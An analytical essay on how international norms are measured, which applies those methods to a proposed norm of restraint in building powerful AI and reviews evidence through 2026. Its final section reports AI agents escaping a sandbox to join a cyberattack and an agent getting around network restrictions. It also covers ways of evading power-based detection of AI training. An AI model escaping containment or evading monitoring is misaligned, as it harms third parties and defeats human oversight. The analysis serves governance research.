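In practice, researchers know which laws a country has and infer θ from them. If θ = 1 and θ = −1 are considered equally likely before looking at the laws, a country with both laws is about 20 times as likely to be at 1 as at −1, and a country with neither is about 20 times as likely to be at −1 as at 1. θ = 1 and θ = −1 explain having only the easy law equally well, but θ = 0 explains it better, so the estimate for a country with only that law falls in the middle.

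A country with only the hard law would get the same middling estimate, because β determines a law's weight in the score and both laws have the same β. If β for the easy law were 0.1, the probability of having it would be 0.75 at θ = 1 and 0.71 at θ = −1, so knowing that a country had it would reveal almost nothing about θ.

The values of α, β and θ are unknown, so they are estimated together, giving more weight to values that would make the observed pattern of laws likely. The estimation also produces a range of uncertainty around each country's score.

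The model also starts from an expectation, called a prior, that a country's θ will be close to what it was the year before. Girard loosens this prior when the government changes, because a new government is likelier to break with the past. Suppose that a country was at 0 last year and that this year's laws, taken alone, point to 1 with a standard error of 0.5. If the prior allows a typical yearly change of 0.1, the new estimate is only 0.04. If a change of government raises that to 0.5, the estimate is 0.5. (Both figures are invented, and ignore what later years would add.)

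This makes sense for norms that governments adopt by passing laws, but it fits less well when a court makes the change. For example, the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015 without any change of government.

### Equality for lesbian, gay and bisexual people

Girard applied the model to the norm of equality for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, using data on 13 policies and laws in 196 countries from 1990 to 2017. Both α and β can vary by year, because a law that only a pioneering country would have passed in 1990 may have been ordinary by 2017.

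This is why Uganda's score falls over the period, and would have fallen even if Uganda had not changed its laws. In the example above, when a law is hard to adopt (α = −1), a country without it is 2.4 times more likely to be at θ = −1 than at θ = 1. Once other countries have adopted the law and α has risen to 1, lacking it is stronger evidence of rejection, because a country without it is then 8.2 times more likely to be at θ = −1 than at θ = 1.

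This can be defended, because a government that ignores what most others now expect is resisting more than one that declined to join a few early adopters. But anyone who saw only the falling line would probably assume that Uganda had cracked down, so the scores need to be read alongside the laws.

Countries' scores worldwide are at first polarised, clustered towards opposite ends of the scale, and then move towards adoption. An average would not show this polarisation, because a world split evenly between 1 and −1 has the same average as one in which every country scores 0.

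The trend is less certain than the ranking of countries within a year. If every θ rises by c and every α falls by βc, then α + βθ stays the same, and so does every probability. The laws alone therefore don't show whether countries became more committed or the policies became easier to adopt. The answer depends on the model's assumptions about how fast each can change.

The scores also depend on the assumption that a country's laws are independent of one another once θ is known, but a country often passes several laws together for some other reason. The European Union required the countries that joined in 2004 to ban discrimination at work on several grounds, including sexual orientation. A government that wanted membership might have passed such a law without caring about this norm. If outside pressure produces several laws at once, the model counts one decision several times.

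Even a correct score measures adoption on paper, not felt obligation. South Africa legalised same-sex marriage in 2006 because its Constitutional Court had given parliament a deadline, although most South Africans disapproved of homosexuality at the time. Its θ would be high on any reasonable set of laws. PoliSciData's *Counting Words, Not Just Acts*, which summarises an article by the political scientist Carla Winston, describes a partial remedy, which is to record the values governments express as well as what they do. Winston's example is transitional justice, the set of norms on how countries should deal with past atrocities. A new government that puts its predecessors on trial may be following such a norm or may want revenge, and a dataset of trials would count the trial either way.

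### When the monitors become stricter

Researchers can read laws in official gazettes, but they usually learn about torture from monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Scores based on the monitors' annual reports hardly changed between the late 1970s and 2010, although democracy and human rights norms had spread. Many scholars concluded that the norms had done little good.

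Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the standard monitors applied had risen instead. They looked harder for abuse and in more places, and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been making opponents disappear for years. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala ran to 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. The CIRI data, which Schmidt and Sikkink also used, rated torture there as frequent in 1981, occasional in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The change between 1991 and 2001 could reflect more torture or just a much longer report.

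To separate the two, Fariss fitted two latent variable models to 13 indicators covering 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010. Eight indicators came from the monitors' reports, which nobody revises after publication. The other five recorded whether genocide, mass killing or political executions occurred in a country in a given year, and scholars update these as new evidence emerges. One model held the standard constant for all the indicators. The other let it vary by year for the eight report-based indicators but held it constant for the other five, which served as the baseline.

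Respect for human rights changed little overall in the model with a constant standard, but in the model with a varying standard it worsened until the late 1970s and then improved. The varying-standard model also fitted much better, scoring 53,706 against 55,027 on a test that penalises complexity, where lower scores are better. A gap of 10 is usually enough to prefer the lower-scoring model.

Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, found that once the data are corrected for the rising standard, countries that ratified the convention against torture were less likely to abuse people than countries that had not. Earlier studies without this correction had found the opposite.

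The most damaging reply to Fariss's model is Cingranelli and Filippov's *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced all the indicators of lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran the model, and got the same improving trend. When they relaxed the model's assumptions so that every indicator could affect the scores to a similar degree, the improvement disappeared. Cingranelli helped to create the CIRI data.

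So the upward trend comes from the data on mass killing, which Fariss had openly used as the baseline. The identical trend from random numbers means that the model's estimated decline in torture is inferred from the decline in massacres, though it does not prove that torture failed to decline. A government may well stop massacring its opponents but continue beating prisoners, and in that case the inference fails.

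In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022) tested the premise that the standard rose. They trained computer programs to predict a country's score from the text of its report, using reports from one ten-year period at a time, from 1977–86 to 2002–11. They then had every program score the reports of 2012–16. If the link between text and score had stayed the same, the programs should have been equally accurate. Instead, those trained on later reports were 20 to 30 percent more accurate, and those trained on early ones were too lenient. The change was largest for torture and political imprisonment, with little or none for killings and disappearances.

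To test whether the change came from the academics who turn the reports into scores, Arnon and colleagues in 2016 removed the dates from reports on 2005 and mixed them with new ones. The coders gave the old reports much the same scores as earlier coders had, so the change probably came from the monitors. However, the experiment covers only ten years. The programs' leniency may also partly reflect vocabulary, because the old reports used to train them lack the newer terms for abuse. In *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural* (2020), Park, Greene and Colaresi also found that the range of rights the reports discuss had grown.

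These studies give reason to doubt the flat scores, but they do not show how much conduct improved. Torture could have declined after 2000 even though the world average stayed flat. Schmidt and Sikkink's comparison between the CIA's partners and other countries is more reliable, because monitors applied roughly the same standard to both groups in any one year.

Governments also respond to being watched. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that when abuse becomes easier to hide, a regime hides more of it and also finds repression more attractive, so total repression rises while visible repression may fall. Records from Brazil's truth commission are consistent with this, since revealed and concealed repression were negatively correlated under the military regime. When repression frightens activists into staying at home,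 there is no incident to record.

Titova and colleagues estimate hidden repression from visible repression and opinion surveys about activists. For Russia between 2020 and 2025, their measure of visible repression rises, much as Freedom House's ratings do, but their estimate of total repression stays close to its maximum throughout. If that is right, much of the apparent deterioration was hidden repression becoming visible. The estimate depends on the model correctly describing how regimes and the public reason, and on Russians answering pollsters honestly, so it is more useful as a warning that trends in visible repression can mislead than as a measurement of repression in Russia.

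### Whether and when countries adopt a norm

Researchers use event history analysis to study what makes a country adopt a norm and how soon. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients survive. A country counts as "at risk" of adopting until it does so, and each year's adoption rate is the number of new adopters divided by the number of countries still at risk. If 10 of 100 countries adopt in the first year, 9 in the second and 8 in the third, the rate is about 10 percent every year. The number of new adopters falls because fewer countries are left, not because the norm is losing momentum. Countries that never adopt stay in the data as holdouts.

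The researcher then looks for whatever raises or lowers the rate. A common form of the model resembles Girard's:

*P(adopts this year, if it has not already) = F(a + bx)*

Suppose x is the share of a country's neighbours that have adopted the norm, and that a = −3 and b = 2. A country with no adopting neighbours has a 5 percent chance of adopting this year, and one where half the neighbours have adopted has a 12 percent chance. We would expect a positive b if the norm spreads from neighbour to neighbour, but also if neighbours have the same aid donors, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish persuasion from pressure.

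*Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* (2025), a handbook chapter, calls statistical estimation of norm adoption the "whether and when test" and says it is the most common quantitative approach in norms research. It recommends using the results to choose cases for closer study. If a country still has not adopted a norm that a model predicts it should have adopted long ago, its archives are a good place to look for a cause the model left out.

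The method could test Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, since a cascade should make the adoption rate jump once about a third of states have adopted the norm. It is less useful for measuring robustness, because a country usually leaves the analysis when it adopts. Finland and Poland would count as successes for the landmine ban even though they later withdrew. To study erosion, a researcher would have to run a second analysis that starts at adoption and measures how long each member stays.

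### Counting what governments say

Researchers can use text to study acceptance of norms as well as conduct, but governments produce more of it than anyone can read. Canfil (2024), in *Until consensus*, collected more than 34,000 official statements about the politics of cyberspace, where scholars had relied on case studies to judge which norms were forming. According to *Quantitative Text Analysis in International Relations* (2026), researchers first counted words from fixed lists or used programs to group documents by topic, and have recently turned to the neural networks behind today's chatbots. These can follow written instructions, such as "mark every speech that treats climate change as a threat to security".

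Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether language models follow annotation instructions as well as people do. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 models and three doctoral students. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

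| | Students with one another | Students with models (all but the oldest) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models did about as well as people, but people did poorly on half the tasks. In one task, students had to find speeches at the United Nations that treated climate change as a security matter. They agreed on 87 percent of their judgements, but such speeches were so rare that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 78 percent. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.43. Norm researchers should expect the same difficulty, since open challenges to a norm are usually rare too.

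Students and models mostly disagreed on the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched a given student about 89 percent of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66 percent when they did not. Clearer instructions raised agreement considerably. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, a revised rulebook raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64. Several newer models reached similar levels, though two weaker models got worse.

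For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 30 of 100 speeches clearly endorse a norm, 50 clearly do not and 20 are ambiguous, the level of endorsement is between 30 and 50 percent. Reporting a range is more honest than forcing a choice, especially for diplomatic language, which is often deliberately vague.

Agreement between coders doesn't solve the problem that Fariss identified. A language model can apply the same rule to speeches from 1990 and 2025, but if governments now talk about human rights in every speech, a rise in endorsements may only reflect a change in diplomatic style. Accurate coding also doesn't separate sincere promises from false ones, since both are coded as promises.

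### Prohibitions with few addressees

Girard's data have up to about 71,000 entries (13 policies in 196 countries over 28 years), and the countries differ on many of the policies. The norm against using nuclear weapons is much harder to study statistically because only nine countries have the weapons and none has used them in war since 1945.

A latent variable model estimates β by comparing the countries that did something with those that did not. If no country did it, there is nothing to compare, and the estimate of β is whatever the researcher assumed at the start. Event history analysis is not much more informative. Even if each of the 81 years since Nagasaki were an independent trial, the absence of nuclear use would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any yearly chance of use from zero to 3.6 percent. At 3.6 percent, the chance of nuclear use within a decade would be about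 31 percent.

Researchers can add indicators that do vary, such as military doctrine and votes on disarmament. But the score would then mostly measure doctrine and votes, and researchers would have to assume that it is linked to restraint in a war, just as Fariss's model assumes that torture declines when massacres do.

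## How an AI forbearance norm could be measured

Since 2025, scientists, politicians and company executives have campaigned for a norm under which actors able to build certain very powerful AI systems should hold back from doing so. It has hardly any history, unlike the norm against using nuclear weapons, which has 81 years. An observer who wants to measure the AI norm first has to decide what counts as holding back.

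### What counts as forbearance

Forbearance means holding back from something that an actor could do and expects to gain from. A company that tests a new model for two months before releasing it has taken a safety precaution, but it has still built the model. A Chinese company that can't buy enough advanced chips because of export controls will train smaller models than it would like, whatever it thinks it ought to do. A company that obeys an order to hold back has shown only that the order worked. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model after American officials examined what it could do.

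Including an expected gain in the definition is awkward, because a leading argument for the norm is that nobody would gain from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). Suppose that a government values a successful superintelligence at 10, a catastrophe at −100 and holding back at 0. It would expect to gain from building superintelligence if it put the chance of catastrophe below about 9 percent. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent would hold back without any norm, while one that puts it at 2 percent and still holds back is forbearing. So the observer has to know what a government believes about the danger as well as what it does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. A moratorium reached for that reason would be poor evidence of a norm.

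A selfish government would accept a higher risk if another country were going to build the system anyway, because holding back would then avoid less of the danger and also mean falling behind. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a choice of this kind but argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting the outcomes.

### Restraint under threat of sabotage

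In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how fear of sabotage alone could keep governments from racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them, so rivals have reason to stop the project either way. They could start with espionage and escalate to secret tampering with the training, open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally missiles. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying to build a superintelligence.

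Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI superpowers and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could check on the other. If they are right, years without a serious attempt at superintelligence would be weak evidence of a norm, just as non-use between two nuclear powers is weak evidence of the nuclear taboo.

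Sabotage could also enforce a norm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as possible retaliation against "norm-violating AI development". An observer would have to check whether the saboteur applies the same rule to its own laboratories, because a saboteur that doesn't is only protecting its position.

A better test would come if the threat weakened. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects might become so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that only missile attacks could stop them, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. If governments continued to show restraint after they had stopped believing in the threat, that would be strong evidence that something other than fear was holding them back.

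### Three versions of the norm

Campaigners disagree about what the norm should forbid. In the table, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at any given time.

| Version | Who must hold back | What they must not do | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Anyone able to build it | Develop it | Completing one or, in stricter proposals, any training above a set size |
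| No self-improving AI without human control | AI companies and state laboratories | Let AI systems design their successors unsupervised | Skipping human approval, or using too new a model for research |
| A slower pace | The few companies at the frontier | Advance as fast as they can | Exceeding a limit on computing, model age or risk |

The best-known wording of the first version is a public statement from October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the attempt. Because the signatories do not name who should impose the ban, the statement is still close to a moral principle by Jurkovich's test, which requires a norm to specify who should do what.

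Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bills. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would apply to every "person or entity", with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. Its definition of superintelligence covers systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. An AI as good as a competent professional at most office work might breach the ban, although Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it a superintelligence.

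If a ban could be broken only by completing a superintelligence, the breach would also be detected too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that states ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a breach that would occur earlier and be easier to measure. This limit would rule out many models that nobody considers superintelligent. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many calculations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four such proposals, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations would break two of them and stay within the other two, though it would need a licence.

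The second version concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the wording that scientists agreed on at a meeting in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." Read literally, this addresses the AI, but its developers are the ones who have to comply. A developer who approved every change without reading it would arguably have complied.

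Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at fully autonomous research, not research in which AI assists people. But companies can move gradually from one to the other, so it is hard to say when a breach occurs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom objected that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the danger. Legro's criterion of specificity has the same weakness, since a precise rule may be easy to evade.

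Some proposals make the second version checkable by setting a minimum age for the models that do research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes US congressman Ro Khanna's stricter plan to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a 14-day wait. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Perfect compliance with a 14-day wait would show much less forbearance than perfect compliance with a nine-month wait.

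The third version calls only for a slower pace. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatories according to Willison. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request for the means to slow down later. The letter does not say that anyone ought to slow down now.

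Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." It is hard to say what the pace should be slower than, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved otherwise. An outsider therefore could not identify a violator.

A numerical limit would make breaches easier to identify. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors could check those shares. In the long run, the project prefers a ceiling on risk, perhaps 1 percent a month, but whether a company had breached it would depend on the assessors' judgement.

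People who support one version of an AI forbearance norm may oppose another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Counting everyone who favours some restraint as a supporter of a single norm would overstate its concordance.

### Why the usual measures fit badly

Very few actors can build the most powerful systems, so the number of supporters is a poor measure of the norm's robustness. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If 190 governments endorsed the norm but the United States and China did not, it would have passed any tipping point based on the number of supporters, but it would restrain almost none of the actors able to build these systems.

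An AI forbearance norm also applies to companies, and an observer has to score them separately from governments because a company may accept a norm that its government rejects, or the reverse. Competition law makes companies' positions harder to score. Amodei notes that companies cannot easily coordinate some limits without government support, so their failure to agree on a limit is weak evidence that they reject it.

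A fixed limit on computation becomes looser as methods improve, because developers need fewer calculations to reach a given capability. If the number halved every year (an invented rate), then after five years a limit of 10²⁵ would permit a model that would once have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶. Every company could have complied throughout, even though the rule had lost most of its effect. If governments kept lowering the limit to compensate, a rise in breaches might only reflect the stricter standard, which is the problem Fariss found in the human rights data.

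Durability can hardly be scored, in part because the October 2025 statement is only fourteen months old. Legro's criterion also covers how a norm has withstood violations, and a violation of the first version might leave no time for a reaction. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to keep control of a fast cycle of self-improvement. Observers therefore have to learn what they can from small breaches, such as a company exceeding a training limit or skipping a promised wait.

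### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the most visible part of AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power). Such a site needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

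A government could make a site harder to find by trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to their owners, and they think further work would still leave about a million untraced.

How much this matters depends on which limit the norm sets. The times below are rough estimates that assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum.

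| Size of site | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | Probably not | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | Usually, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | Very probably, though not certainly | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

Outsiders would have a fair chance of catching a breach of the loosest limit but very little chance with the strictest, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

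Finding a data centre does not reveal whether a company is training a new model there or only running finished ones for customers. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether this cycle can be detected with a meter on a whole facility. Over a day of observation, the most effective evasion method avoided detection in 13 percent of runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. That is impressive, but other work with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm, and an AI system that is designing its successor may have a similar pattern of power use to one that is answering customers' questions.

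Research is even harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that around half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Researchers often need far more chips to test whether an idea works at full size, which gives inspectors a second chance to detect the work. Scher lists 28 ways of checking on research, many of which rely on people, such as whistleblowers, interviewees and resident auditors. As AI systems take over the research, there will be fewer people to ask. *Comprehension Audits* adds that rules that apply only when a company releases a model publicly don't cover its use inside the company.

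For the same reason, release dates are a poor measure of how fast a company's models are improving. A company could release new models less often while its private ones improved as fast as before.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from inside the states being monitored. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that states could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with little preparation, but that monitoring through the chips still needs substantial research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because inspectors can often make up for missing technology if states give them physical access.

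### Signs that would tell a norm from self-interest

The table lists signs an observer could look for. The best ones are those that a binding norm makes much likelier than self-interest does.

| Sign | What a binding norm predicts | What self-interest alone predicts | How well it tells them apart | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader holds back while ahead | It goes on holding back as rivals close in | It resumes once its lead is in danger | Well, if the lead is really at risk | Partly |
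| Rivals match the restraint without being forced | They match it even if they could overtake | They overtake, unless all prefer a joint halt | Fairly well | Partly |
| A threat or shortage ends | Restraint continues | Restraint soon ends | Very well | Partly, after a wait |
| Violators explain themselves | They deny the breach or claim an exception | They announce it proudly, or offer excuses to calm regulators | Moderately | Yes, if the breach comes to light |
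| Governments criticise their own firms | They treat domestic and foreign breaches alike | They criticise only foreign firms | Well | Yes |
| Developers admit inspectors | Some do so before their rivals | They wait for rivals, or want to reassure customers | Moderately | Yes |
| Officials and executives talk in private | Some call building the system wrong | They discuss only cost, danger and rivals | Very well | Rarely, through leaks or archives |
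| Governments and companies sign pledges | They sign | They also sign | Poorly | Yes |

A leading company's restraint is weaker evidence of a norm if its lead is comfortable. A company a year ahead loses little by waiting two months, and a general slowdown might suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If it works that way, the companies that take part will give up little, and their restraint will be weak evidence of a norm. A case in which holding back means being overtaken would be a better test.

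Whether matching a rival's halt is evidence of a norm depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which any company would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing whatever the others do, so if they choose only once, self-interest predicts that nobody will match a halt. But perhaps each would rather stop than race, provided that the others stop too. In that case, good information about one another would be enough for selfish companies to match a halt. Restraint where cheating would go unnoticed would distinguish a norm from self-interest, but outsiders would rarely learn of it for the same reason.

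Excuses would at least show that developers expect disapproval. So far some feel no need to make any, and they announce their plans openly, which no government does with a nerve gas programme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions, for example, that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

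Criticism by a firm's own government is probably the most useful publicly reported sign that the norm is robust, because governments want their companies to win and so have a motive to stay silent. The criticism has to concern the forbidden act, since a government may also quarrel with an AI company over jobs, privacy or military contracts. It also has to come from the administration in power. Sanders and Casar's bill shows that some American legislators accept the first version of the norm, but neither belongs to the administration that would have to enforce it.

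## The evidence for an AI forbearance norm up to December 2026

Between late July and the end of November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and Anthropic put off training its next one. Both companies gave safety as the reason. A pause is forbearance only if the company gave up an expected gain. Testing, monitoring and outside audits are precautions rather than forbearance, because a company can take them while still building as fast as it can.

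The table scores precautions and forbearance separately, by how many critical actors meet each test. The critical actors here are the governments of the United States and China and the dozen or so companies at or near the frontier. A score of 0 means none of them meet the test, 1 means one or two do, 2 means several, 3 means most, including at least one of the two governments, and 4 means nearly all, including both governments.

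| Heading | Precautions | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: have they said what is required, clearly enough to check? | 3 | 1 |
| Concordance: have they endorsed it? | 3 | 2 |
| Conduct: have they done it? | 2 | 1 |
| Justifications: do they speak of it as something they owe? | 2 | 1 |
| Third-party reactions: do they object when others fail to do it? | 1 | 0 |

The scores are judgements, and another scorer could reasonably move most of them by a point.

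### Specificity

Anthropic has adopted the most precise limit so far. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's 30 November promise. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether it complies. How much the promise restricts Anthropic depends on which models count as advancing the frontier and whether each small improvement starts a new wait. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking its word.

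Other statements are much vaguer. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. OpenAI supports "pacing the frontier" through collective action by companies and government measures, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, leaves the concrete proposals for later. The 1,386 people who have so far signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask only for tools for slowing down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act specifies more clearly who must hold back and what happens if they don't, but it is a bill with no legal force.

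It is easier to check whether a company has taken precautions than whether it is moving slowly enough, because several of the precautions have deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

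### Concordance

The widest agreement on slowing down came over one weekend. Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed a slower pace, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Most campaigns for a new norm get less support from critical actors than this, which is why the score is 2. But a slower pace is the weakest of the three versions of the norm, and none of the executives had to give anything up that weekend. The ban on superintelligence would score 0 by itself, because Amodei opposes it and neither government supports it.

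Parekh sums up the two governments' response by saying that Washington and Beijing "pass". Since then the American government has endorsed precautions. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the December deadlines put into practice. Amodei notes that the Accord recommended steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Such steps would help an observer detect a breach of a forbearance norm, but they don't oblige anyone to hold back.

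Trump's statements have been mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg). The change from September to November is progress for precautions, but in none of these remarks did he suggest that American companies should build less than they can.

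Members of Congress have gone further than the president. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September, and in November Casar told *Reason* that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. His move from the first version of the norm to the second suggests he thinks the narrower ban has a better chance of passing.

Other countries' endorsements also concern precautions. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration of 9 November by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.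 On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera). Guterres does not control an AI laboratory himself, and the countries have not yet answered.

China's government set out its position before the pauses. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI to remain under human control. It also said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China thus supported precautions but objected to any restraint that some countries impose on others. Beijing has also shown some willingness to share information.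 In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drafted by a national industry alliance. They promised to test their models and to be more open about safety. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the following month that these commitments resembled those of Western companies. Neither set of commitments rules out pursuing superintelligence, which Alibaba has publicly said it intends to do.

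Most critical actors have endorsed some precautions, including both governments in different documents. Precautions score 3 rather than 4 because the two governments have not yet committed to a shared text.

### Conduct

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Stated cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from late July | Some of OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Its agents had attacked another company | Part of the work resumed; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
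| From 7 August | OpenAI's work on its Astra model wherever security was too weak | It could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got around network restrictions | OpenAI moved frontier training to an offline environment |
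| November to January (planned) | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | A decision to raise its safety standards | Not over; Anthropic may extend it |

In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

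The slowdown of Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI had set the condition for it in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, defines a "critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards before development of such a model continues, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI followed this rule when it slowed Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model over its hacking ability.

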